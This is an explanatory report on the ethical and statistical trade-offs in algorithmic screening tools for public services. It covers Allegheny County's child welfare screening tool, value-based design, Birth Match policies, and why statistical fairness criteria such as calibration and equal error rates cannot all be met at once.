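# Choosing Among Fairness and Ethical Values in Algorithmic Tools for Public Services

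## How a screening tool works in a child welfare agency

Public agencies use screening tools to help decide which families to investigate, which benefit claims to check for fraud and which applicants get scarce help such as housing. A screening tool is a statistical model whose score helps staff decide whether a report or an application gets further action. In child welfare, an agency wants a tool that helps it find children in danger, leave other families alone, treat racial groups equally and give parents some way to contest a decision. These aims conflict, and whoever designs the tool makes trade-offs among them, deliberately or not.

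The best-documented case is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. It was the first automated predictive model to guide decisions in a child protection system.

### From the hotline call to a possible removal

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a six-year-old girl who comes to school hungry and unwashed. She lives with her parents and her 13-year-old brother. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that state staff first sort a report into one of two legal classes. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the AFST.) Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate every one. General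 Protective Services (GPS) reports mostly allege neglect, or inadequate care by a parent, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. The teacher's call becomes a GPS report.

A call screener in Allegheny County reads the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to screen the report in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. A supervisor reviews the recommendation. Staff may visit the family before they decide, which the county calls a field screen. Staff screened out 52 percent of General Protective Services (GPS) reports between April 2010 and May 2016, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of reports on the tool from the county's Department of Human Services.

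If the agency screens a report in, an investigator visits the home, asks teachers and relatives about the parenting, and may gather medical information. State law allows 60 days for this, so the family can wait two months for the outcome. About one in three American children has some contact with the child protection system by 18. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST by the American Civil Liberties Union, estimates that more than half of Black children face an investigation. Most investigations do not confirm the allegation. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) cites federal figures for 2024 showing that agencies nationally accepted 47.1 percent of reports and found about one in six of the children in those accepted reports to be victims.

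An investigation can bring help as well. Allegheny County used to withhold most services until a caseworker had opened a case, but since 2023 it has offered in-home support, transport and goods during the investigation. The county's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that 1,759 families received this help in the 2024-25 fiscal year and that 78 percent of them never had a case opened. Officials credit the early help for this, but they give no comparison group, and many of those families might have avoided a case anyway.

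When the investigator and a supervisor open a case, the family may face regular monitoring and services that are sometimes compulsory. As a last resort, a court orders the child removed from the home because of an unresolved, imminent danger. In the data of Rittenhouse and colleagues, 9.2 percent of the GPS reports that staff screened in led to the removal of at least one child within three months.

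Removing children from their homes does harm, even when it is necessary. An Idaho official quoted in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* calls foster care "traumatic for children" and disruptive for families. In Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), Davene Roseborough, a former foster child, describes being moved from home to home, locks on refrigerators and cabinets, and one house where she got no dinner unless she was back by 6 p.m. According to a United Nations report that StateScoop summarises, more than three quarters of American children who enter foster care do so after allegations of neglect, and in many of those cases the underlying problem is poverty, such as unstable housing or too little food.

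If the county screens out the call and the girl is in danger at home, she stays in danger, and no one from the agency visits. Among Allegheny children whose reports staff screened out between 2010 and 2014, 53 percent were the subject of another report within two years and 5 percent had entered foster care. (For children whose reports staff screened in, the figures were 45 and 13 percent.) Some of those later removals will reflect new trouble rather than a danger that screeners overlooked. Deaths and near-deaths are rarer. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) describes dozens of children who died or nearly died after Kentucky officials had screened out earlier reports about them. The count doesn't show how many of these children an investigation would have saved.

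### From county records to a score

Allegheny's screeners could look up a family's history long before 2016, because the county links records from many of its services in one data warehouse. But they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not check whether they had looked. One screener might treat a father's recent jail term as decisive, while another might never open the file. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* confirms that the county used no structured risk assessment at the screening stage.

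Screeners still review the allegations and the family's history first, then run the AFST. For each child on a report, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Removal is the model's target, the recorded outcome that its developers trained it to predict.

The county adopted the second version of the tool in late 2018. To build it, the developers took 45,801 records from 2010 to 2014, each pairing one child with one report that the county had investigated, so that they could see whether the child was then removed from home. They used 32,224 of the records to fit the model and kept 13,577 to test it. Each record had 451 variables describing the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and the report itself. Some came from the child welfare agency's own files, such as the number of earlier reports. Others came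 from the county jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and birth records, which showed whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had paid for the delivery. Race was not a predictor. The developers applied LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, and it kept 126 variables. To score a new child, the model multiplies each variable by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

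Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 instead of that probability. The developers ranked the children's probabilities and cut the ranking into 20 equal bands, so a score of 20 means the top five percent and a score of 1 the bottom five. This rank is easy to misread as a percentage. In the second version's test data, around 55 percent of records with a score of 20 ended in removal; the ACLU auditors, citing an earlier analysis, put the rate for top scorers below half. The auditors also point out that the comparison group stays fixed, so a child who came to the county's attention in 2021 was ranked against children from 2010 to 2014.

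If one picks at random a child whom a court later removed and a child who stayed at home, the second version of the model gives the removed child the higher probability about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

A household's score is the highest score of any child on the report, and the screener sees only that score. If the girl in the example scores 9 and her brother, who has been on juvenile probation, scores 18, the screener sees only the 18, even though the teacher called about the girl.

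### What the score sets in motion

The county has a protocol for each end of the scale. In the latest version that the ACLU auditors describe, the high-risk protocol covers any report with a score of 18 or more and at least one child under 16. The siblings' report qualifies. The screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the report goes to investigation by default. A supervisor can override the default but, under the 2019 rules, must give written reasons. The low-risk protocol covers reports on which every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. The system recommends screening these reports out, but staff can still investigate without special approval. For all other reports, the screener sees the score but no recommendation.

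The cut-offs have changed over time. In 2019, the low-risk protocol required scores below 11 and children aged 12 or older, and only 4 percent of reports met it. Another 24 percent fell under the high-risk protocol, and the remaining 72 percent were left to the screener's discretion. Staff may make little use of scores in that middle range. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones and seldom changed a decision to match the model.

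The score does not affect whether CPS reports are investigated, because state law requires an investigation of each one. A high score on another type of report can lead to an investigation, but investigators never see the score, and it is not in the file when they consider removing a child.

The AFST remains in use. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County's current public page on the model, staff consult the score alongside their own experience and clinical expertise. The page describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is looser than the technical documents, where the model predicts removal. These outcomes differ because a child can be harmed without a court ever acting, or removed from a home where they would have been safe.

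Few other agencies have followed Allegheny. Most in the United States still rely on manual questionnaires with fixed weights, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare, which favours predictive models. StateScoop counted only a handful of adopters in December 2025, including Los Angeles County and New York City. The number is likely to grow. ACF is funding three-year pilots due to start on September 30, 2026, some of which will sort hotline calls, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

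Agencies have also begun to try AI language models, mostly for paperwork. *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare* (Schwartz, 2026) describes early use in several states to answer policy questions, summarise case histories and draft notes. Schwartz found few mature applications, and none of the agencies at the roundtable behind his report wanted to copy the AFST.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

A rule such as "18 or more" sets a threshold, the lowest score at which a tool flags a case. Every report then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the tool flagged it and whether the target outcome occurred. The table applies the second version's published test results for the high-risk protocol to 1,000 reports.

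| | A child removed within two years | No child removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 113 (true positives) | 125 (false positives) | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 (false negatives) | 664 (true negatives) | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that experiences the outcome, here 211 in 1,000, or about 21 percent. It would be lower among all calls to the hotline, because the test data contain only reports that staff judged worth investigating.

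Three further rates come from the same counts, with different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags (125 of 789, or 16 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag (98 of 211, or 46 percent). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (113 of 238, or just under 48 percent). So the tool wrongly flags only about one in six of the families who keep their children, but these families make up more than half of all the families it flags.

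Here, "true" and "false" refer only to whether the child was removed. If the tool flagged a report, the case counts as a false positive when an investigator found real danger but resolved it without going to court, and as a true positive when the child was removed, even if the removal should never have happened.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the removals but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. If the county flagged every report, it would catch all 211 removals but also flag 789 other households. If it flagged none, it would have no false positives but miss all 211 removals. A better model would make fewer errors of both kinds, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

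That choice implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Suppose an unnecessary investigation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of *k*. If the probability of the outcome is *p*, flagging a report has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, the chance that the investigation was unnecessary, and leaving it has an expected loss of *k* × *p*. Flagging is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). An agency that thinks the two errors are equally bad should flag only reports with a probability above 50 percent. If it thinks a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and if it thinks a missed case is nine times as bad, to 10 percent. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that an investigation would avert the harm and that all missed cases are equally grave. Any threshold also implies some value of *k*, even if no one at the agency ever discussed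 one. In the table, the county's cut-off of 18 limits unnecessary flags to 125 but misses 98 removals.

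## The values at stake and how they conflict

When an agency sets a threshold, it weighs missed cases against unnecessary investigations, but it also has other concerns. Parents want to know why an investigator came to the door, staff have limited hours, and the county holds records that families gave to a clinic or a shelter for other purposes. Some of the values also seem alike but can support different decisions in a particular case.

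### Values that are easy to confuse

Child safety means protection from abuse and neglect. Child well-being is broader and covers a child's health, development and emotional security. The hungry girl in the teacher's call may be safe with her parents but still do badly because they can't afford enough food. A court that removed her from real danger could still set back her schooling. *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (Daro, 2019) assesses an Allegheny County programme that uses a predictive model to decide which parents of newborns to offer the most intensive voluntary support. It lists child safety and healthy development separately and describes them, along with parental autonomy, as "often competing values".

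Family integrity is the interest that parents, children and siblings share in staying together. Parental rights are legal claims that a parent holds against the state, such as the right to keep custody unless a court finds grounds to end it. If foster care separates a brother and sister, the family loses some of its integrity even if the parents keep all their rights. A parent who signs a child over to an agency exercises a parental right but breaks up the family.

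Equality between groups means that a tool treats Black and white families alike overall on some statistical measure. Several such measures exist, and they conflict. Treatment as an individual means that the agency judges a family on its own conduct. Keddell (2019), in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*, argues that risk scores threaten this second value because they rest on a family's similarity to a group instead of its current behaviour. Meeting one value does not guarantee the other, since a tool could flag the same share of every racial group and still judge families by their similarity to a group, while caseworkers could study each family with care and still investigate one group far more than another over a year.

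On transparency, the Annie E. Casey Foundation (2020), a children's charity that consulted data scientists, civil rights groups and family advocates, says agencies owe the public evidence about how they use such tools and with what effects. The family concerned also needs to be able to contest a decision, which requires notice, reasons and access to someone who can change the outcome. A published list of the AFST's 126 variables would not tell the girl's parents which record raised her brother's score or get a mistaken record corrected.

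Privacy is control over who sees information about a family and what they do with it. It differs from freedom from intrusion at home because an agency can link a family's records without visiting the home. Keddell points out that families have usually not consented to this linking. The Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025) describes child welfare records as especially sensitive because contact with the system has serious consequences and is unevenly distributed by race and wealth.

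Efficient use of staff is an ethical value as well as a budget matter. Veale, in *Connecting diverse public sector values with the procurement of machine learning systems*, follows the public administration scholar Christopher Hood in treating it as one of three families of public values; the other two are resilience, and fairness and honesty. In child welfare it also affects safety, because time spent with a family that needs no help is unavailable to one that does. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, explain that maltreatment is rare enough that a prevention programme without good targeting must serve a great many families to produce a detectable change. But even an accurate tool may not save staff time. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, observed an agency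 for two years and found caseworkers doing extra work to repair the disruption that algorithms had caused.

### Finding the values in an agency's rules

Any list of the values at stake depends on who draws it up. Value sensitive design, a framework from the study of human-computer interaction, is meant to make drawing up that list more systematic. Batya Friedman, who led the work, and her colleagues want designers to account for human values throughout the design process. They offer an incomplete list of 12 values as a starting point and survey 14 methods for identifying and applying values. In one of these methods, value source analysis, designers examine where a project's values come from.

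Rodriguez, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Justice*, applied this method to child welfare policy in New York State. They found only one earlier use of it, and they note that researchers tend to apply the wider framework to technologies already in use. They argue that an agency's written rules limit what any tool can do there, so designers should learn how those rules already define justice before introducing their own definitions.

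The team collected 23,298 child welfare statutes and regulations, totaling over 13 million words, from every state, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico as of 2020, leaving out adoption law. They ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and used its 74 topics to start a codebook, a list of labels for marking up passages. They then selected 379 New York policies, and a subject expert and a novice coded each one by hand in the summer of 2021. This produced 481 themes, which contained 282 subthemes.

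To study justice, the researchers kept only the 5,746 excerpts marked with at least one of 15 themes about the rules of child protection. Most were a sentence long. The lead author spent six months in 2024 deriving definitions of justice from the text and another three refining them with a senior colleague. Finally, a language model converted the excerpts into numerical vectors and retrieved the 20 closest in meaning to a set of key phrases for each principle. Two of the researchers used the results to make the definitions more precise.

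The article refers to thirteen principles of justice, but its table of definitions lists twelve: transparency, well-being, dignified experience, autonomy of children, proprietary rights of family relations, liberty of faith, relationships of care, protection from exposure to harm, standards for action, fairness, accountability and equity. A second table, of sample passages, also lists twelve, but it has "right to life" in place of "dignified experience" and "ethics" in place of "standards for action".

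"Proprietary rights" means that family members continue to belong to one another during a court case. "Relationships of care" covers ties of blood, birth and association, including membership in a tribe. "Standards for action" are due process rules on when the state may intervene against a parent's wishes. Protection from harm includes harm by the agency itself, so New York requires staff to coordinate interviews and spare a child from repeating the same account. Accountability applies both to parents, who can lose a child if they fail in certain duties, and to workers, who can lose their jobs if they ignore the code of conduct.

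Most of the values defined earlier have some counterpart among the twelve. Efficiency has none, which is unsurprising in a search for justice, and privacy appears only as the part of transparency that restricts what an agency may publish. Under New York's rules, a court appointing a guardian should, if practicable, choose someone of the child's own religion, a value that a software designer might easily overlook.

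The principles overlap somewhat. One sentence about a child's ability to consent to medical care is the example for both "right to life" and "autonomy of children". The computer search was also a poor check on protection from harm, because its key phrases for that principle were "equitable", "impartial", "dispassionate" and "objective", which are more likely to retrieve rules about neutrality.

From the principles, Rodriguez and colleagues derive eight guidelines for anyone building an AI tool for human services:

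1. Define the best outcome as part of a process that strengthens the person's main safe relationships.
2. Publish documents about all inputs and outputs that everyone involved can understand.
3. Give the quality of a decision as much weight as its speed or precision, and leave the person better off than before.
4. Treat each row of data as a real person whose present, and not their past, determines their future.
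5. Take the measures of success from state and local policy, and work with other disciplines where those measures are qualitative.
6. Examine a tool's real-world outcomes before its statistical strengths.
7. Restrain the system's tendency towards "type II errors" while still protecting the most vulnerable.
8. Accept the burden of proving that the tool's output is the least harmful course of action.

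The term "type II error" in the seventh guideline is confusing. It normally means a false negative, here a child in danger whom the agency misses, but the surrounding argument is about needless intervention, so the researchers appear to mean false positives. The fourth guideline, taken literally, would rule out the AFST, because the tool predicts a child's future largely from the family's past contact with public agencies.

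### Three kinds of conflict

The guidelines don't cover what a designer should do when two principles conflict, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave that problem to later research. A useful first step is to identify the type of conflict, since more data will help with only some types.

Sometimes an agency can't fully meet two values at once. Veale explains that deleting race from a dataset does not prevent discrimination, because combinations of other variables can stand in for it. Methods for removing the bias therefore tend to need the sensitive data, while European privacy law presses agencies to hold as little of it as possible. People can agree entirely on what equality and privacy mean and still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, though better techniques may reduce the sacrifice.

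In other cases, people hold the same value but interpret it differently. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean giving everyone the same thing or giving everyone what they need, which is often called equity. Hello Baby uses both interpretations. Every new parent hears about the available services, and those the model ranks at highest risk also get a case manager. Data on outcomes can't show which interpretation is right, so someone has to choose and should be open about having done so.

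Conflict can also arise when everyone agrees on a value but several people have a claim to it. Daro warns that if Hello Baby gives its highest-scoring families priority for limited places, struggling families with lower scores may find fewer left, even though prevention programmes have a better record with families like them. Everyone involved wants children to be well, but the programme must decide which children to help first. The same difficulty arises within a household, since Keddell observes that the rights of parents and children coincide in some respects and diverge in others, which makes it hard to say to whom a tool should be fair.

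### A hard case: Birth Match

Birth Match is the practice of checking new birth records against child welfare records, so that an agency learns when a parent with a serious past case has another baby. It requires no allegation about the newborn. The AFST, by contrast, produces a score only after someone has called the hotline, "rather than at the birth of a child" (Dare and Gambrill 2017, *Ethical Analysis*).

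Michigan introduced Birth Match after a father in Detroit killed his baby daughter and another infant in the city was severely beaten in the same week in 2000. Courts had already terminated parental rights to older children in both families. In Child Welfare Monitor's *Using child welfare data to learn from the past* (2022), Marie Cohen, who supports Birth Match, found it in five states: Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Maryland and Missouri. Rodriguez and colleagues also count New York. However, the New York City version described in the Government Innovators Network's *Protecting Newborns from Harm with Data-Sharing* relied on caseworkers to notice pregnancies and new babies in families they already supervised.

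The rules vary widely by state. Texas looks back two years, Maryland and Missouri ten, and Michigan and Minnesota as far back as their records go. A match leads to a regular investigation in Michigan, Minnesota and Texas. Maryland's legislators were more cautious and provided for an assessment instead in the law they enacted in 2009. An earlier bill had failed in committee in 2008, partly over the confidentiality of birth records.

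Under the Maryland Department of Human Services' *Birth Match Response Policy* (2025), local staff visit the home within five days and finish the assessment within 30. If three attempts to meet the family fail, staff look for new contact details in the family's benefit records and approach the hospital, relatives and former service providers. The family can refuse staff entry unless staff suspect abuse or neglect, but it cannot refuse the data match or this search.

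According to results Cohen obtained from the states, in the 2019 fiscal year Texas matched 1,138 infants and investigated 302 families because of a match. Of these families, 70 received services at home and 28 had a child removed. Michigan matched 1,188 infants and carried out 484 investigations for that reason, which led to 49 open cases and 24 removals. Many of the remaining infants already had an open investigation or case.

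Removals followed about 9 percent of the Texas investigations and 5 percent of those in Michigan. Cohen suspects poor follow-up, and she cites a former Michigan official who reviewed such cases and concluded that investigators were ignoring agency policy. But the figures would also be low if most of the parents were no longer dangerous. Nobody has done the research needed to distinguish between these explanations. For *Predictive Analytics In Child Welfare*, Lanier and Gibbs interviewed the state officials in charge and heard of little or no evaluation. They also object that no evidence shows that a past termination of parental rights indicates the highest risk.

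All three kinds of conflict appear here. Child safety and family integrity conflict because checking on more newborns means intruding on more families. Maryland accepts some risk to infants by letting parents refuse.

Supporters and critics of Birth Match can disagree about what it means to treat someone as an individual. A supporter can say that Birth Match judges parents by their own past actions, which is more individual than a score derived from data on thousands of other families. A critic can reply that individual treatment means looking at who the person is now, and that a mother who lost a child nine years ago may have recovered. Richard Barth, a professor of social work who favours Birth Match, told the Government Innovators Network that the case for a fresh start justifies assessing such mothers fairly but doesn't justify overlooking the risk.

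A visit helps an infant in real danger but only disrupts the lives of infants in the other matched families. Rodriguez and colleagues treat an investigation as a harm to the newborn and cite an estimate that the harm it is meant to prevent occurs in under 1 percent of high-risk cases. The balance looks different if one counts every danger serious enough for removal, as the Texas and Michigan figures do. Parents can also have opposing claims. Maryland staff need written consent from the parent with the past case before they tell the other parent about it, unless the disclosure would let the other parent substantially reduce the risk to the child.

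A dispute can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a conflict between a newborn's safety and a mother's rights is both a conflict between values and a conflict between people. Sorting disputes this way still helps in choosing a remedy. Voluntary visits reduce the intrusion, and a follow-up study could show how many infants benefit, but neither would settle whether it is fair to judge a mother today by a court case from nine years ago.

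### Can written policy be trusted as a source of values?

Rodriguez and colleagues criticise Birth Match for promoting protection from harm and accountability at the expense of family rights, relationships of care and transparency. But Birth Match is written policy in Maryland, where a statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Family Law § 5-715* (2025), requires the child welfare agency and the courts to pass on the names of the parents concerned. An analyst who searched Maryland's rules for the state's values would find Birth Match among those rules, and would need some other standard to conclude that it gets the balance wrong.

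A broader objection is that the rules themselves may be unjust. According to the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), the child welfare system treats insecure housing, inadequate healthcare and low wages as parents' moral failings, and it intervenes more often in Black and Indigenous families as a way of regulating them. If that is right, a tool that faithfully follows policy will reproduce the injustice on a larger scale.

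Policy can also protect children too little. In December 2025, police in Idaho found a 12-day-old boy named Benjamin dead in the home of parents who had lost their rights to five older children. The state's health and social services ombudsman (HSSO) concluded that every agency had followed law and policy, but could not say whether a different policy would have saved him. Legislators then changed the rules. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Newborn Safety Review*, the department has 12 hours to verify a claim by a mandatory reporter (someone legally required to report suspected abuse) that the parent of a child under one has a listed risk factor, such as a past termination of rights. If the claim is true, the case gets the most urgent response.

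Cohen, in *Protecting new babies born to maltreaters*, says the law does too little because it does nothing for infants nobody reports. One legislator quoted in KIVI's *Idaho lawmakers advance bill requiring faster checks on at-risk babies* (2026) thought it went too far and violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A designer who took values from Idaho's rules in 2025 would have balanced them differently from one who did so a year later.

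Rodriguez and colleagues accept that policy may express a value in the wrong way, but they argue that a tool that departs far from policy will probably fail unless reformers change the policy too. Caseworkers treat policy as paramount, so they are likely to set aside a tool built on a different idea of fairness, even if that idea is better.

This is plausible as a prediction about what staff will use, but it does not show that the values in the rules are good, and ready adoption could make a tool more harmful. The reply supports using policy more narrowly, as a guide to the duties that bind an agency and the changes that would need new legislation. Whether those duties are just is a separate question, on which people with experience of the system may disagree with those who wrote its rules. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should include the views of people with that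 experience.

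## Why statistical definitions of fairness conflict

An agency that promises to treat racial groups equally still has to decide which rate should be the same for each group. It could compare how often its tool flags families, how often it flags them needlessly, how often it misses a child in danger, or how often its flags are correct. Requiring any one of these rates to be equal across groups is a statistical fairness criterion. When the outcome a tool predicts is more common in one group than in another, it is mathematically impossible for any realistic tool to meet all of the main criteria at once, so better software can't remove the conflict.

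### Five criteria

Suppose a county compares two groups of families, A and B. The table lists the five most common fairness criteria and the kind of complaint each one addresses.

| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups | The complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all families that the tool flags | "Investigators come to our doors more often than to theirs." |
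| Equal false positive rates | Among families without the outcome, the share that the tool flags | "They bother our blameless families more than other blameless families." |
| Equal false negative rates | Among families with the outcome, the share that the tool fails to flag | "They overlook more of our children who are in danger." |
| Equal positive predictive value | Among flagged families, the share with the outcome | "They flag us on weaker grounds." |
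| Calibration within groups | The rate of the outcome at each score | "The same score means one thing for us and another for them." |

An agency can check selection rates on the day it runs the tool. To check the other four criteria, it has to wait to see what happens to the families and trust its own records of those outcomes.

Most of the criteria have several names. Equal selection rates are also called statistical parity, demographic parity or independence. Equality in both error rates is called error rate balance, equalized odds or separation. Predictive parity usually means equal positive predictive value.

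A tool can be calibrated within groups without having equal positive predictive value, or the reverse, although the two measures sound similar. Suppose a tool gives only two scores above its threshold, 30 percent and 70 percent, and both are accurate for both groups. If half of the flagged families in group A have the higher score, 50 percent of the flags in that group are correct. If only a quarter of the flagged families in group B have it, 40 percent of that group's flags are correct.

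Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, treat this as the normal result of applying one threshold to calibrated scores. They give a method that finds the best decisions that are equally reliable for both groups, both when flagging people and when not flagging them. The method requires data on each person's group, and it may decide some borderline cases by lottery.

### The COMPAS dispute

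As Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), specialists in educational and employment testing proposed competing definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that they could not all hold at once. The current debate dates from 2016 and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses more than 100 factors to produce a score from 1 to 10, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017).

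Journalists at ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had labelled Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found the scores calibrated.

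Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed 6,150 of the Broward County records and found that both sides' figures were correct. Her regression results imply false positive rates of about 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge narrowed that gap but did not close it. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the "high-risk" cut-off too low, but a large gap remained at the higher cut-off they preferred. Positive predictive values were similar for the two groups at both cut-offs.

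In these data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that meets Northpointe's criterion cannot also meet ProPublica's.

### The arithmetic of error rates

Her proof needs only the definitions of the rates. Take a group of *n* people with a base rate of *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. There are *np* people with the outcome, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them:

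true positives = *np* × (1 − FNR)

A share PPV of all flags is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

false positives = *np* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by *n*(1 − *p*), the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of the outcome, can differ on the right-hand side. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never finds anyone with the outcome. An agency can equalise any two of the three rates, but the formula then determines the third.

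Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could lower its false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the high-risk label equally reliable, only if it missed about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

The formula uses only counts of people, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, however someone reaches it. A county that stopped using its screening tool and relied on call screeners would face the same constraint but have more trouble measuring it.

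### Two groups of 1,000 children

An example with round numbers shows who is worse off. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 children. In group A, 200 are in danger (a base rate of 20 percent), and in group B, 100 are (10 percent). For now, we assume that the county's records identify these children correctly.

The county starts with a tool that has a PPV of 50 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in both groups. It finds 120 of the 200 endangered children in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B. Half of all flags are wrong, so group A also gets 120 needless flags and group B gets 60. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that when base rates differ, an agency can equalize PPV and FNR only by accepting unequal false positive rates. Here, a safe family has a 15 percent chance of a needless flag in group A and a 6.7 percent chance in group B.

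Parents in group A object, and the county raises the threshold for their group until its FPR is also 6.7 percent. Suppose the tool now finds 80 endangered children in group A instead of 120. The table shows this change and another option.

| | Endangered children flagged | Needless flags | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at the start | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 15% | 40% | 50% |
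| Group B at the start | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 6.7% | 40% | 50% |
| Group A with a higher threshold | 80 of 200 | 53 of 800 | 6.7% | 60% | 60% |
| Group B with group A's original error rates | 60 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 15% | 40% | 31% |

With the higher threshold, the tool no longer flags 67 safe families in group A, but it also misses 40 endangered children in that group whom it used to flag. Nothing changes for group B. The county has answered the complaint about blameless families, but an endangered child in group A now has a 60 percent chance of being missed, compared with 40 percent in group B. Staff have 107 fewer flagged cases to investigate. The flags that remain in group A are also more likely to be correct than those in group B, so parents in group B could now say that the county flags them on weaker grounds.

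The county could instead lower the threshold for group B until its false positive rate rises to 15 percent. That would add 75 needless flags in group B but would also find some more of its endangered children. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this approach in a simulation of 20,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At any shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Lowering the threshold for the other group equalized the two false positive rates at 26.9 percent.

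Equalising both error rates is harder. In the example, the tool separates safe from endangered children better in group B, where it finds 60 percent of the endangered children at an FPR of 6.7 percent, compared with 40 percent in group A. The county can't match that performance in group A without a better model, so it would have to make the tool worse for group B. The last row of the table shows one way to do this, which gives group B 75 extra needless flags without finding any more endangered children. Matsui Smola and Smola saw this pattern in tests on three real datasets, where the whole loss fell on the easier-to-predict group when error rates were made exactly equal.

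Few agencies would choose the option in that last row as it stands. But Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal PPV may sometimes be best, because equalising only one error rate may widen the gap in the other. The higher threshold for group A equalised one error rate but widened the gap in the other.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Many tools produce a probability and leave the decision to staff. For these, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem. They considered three conditions:

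1. The scores are calibrated within groups, so that of the people in either group who score 30 percent, 30 percent have the outcome.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. If a score violates the second, for instance, it rates safe families in one group as riskier on average than safe families in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

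The proof takes a few lines. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, because the probabilities add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Now let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. By the second and third conditions, *x* and *y* are the same for both groups. In a group with base rate *p*, the overall average is therefore

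(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

For group A in the example, with a base rate of 20 percent, this becomes 4*x* + *y* = 1. For group B, at 10 percent, it becomes 9*x* + *y* = 1. Both equations can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so every safe child scores 0 and every endangered child scores 100 percent. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One of them gives every child the same score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless for screening.

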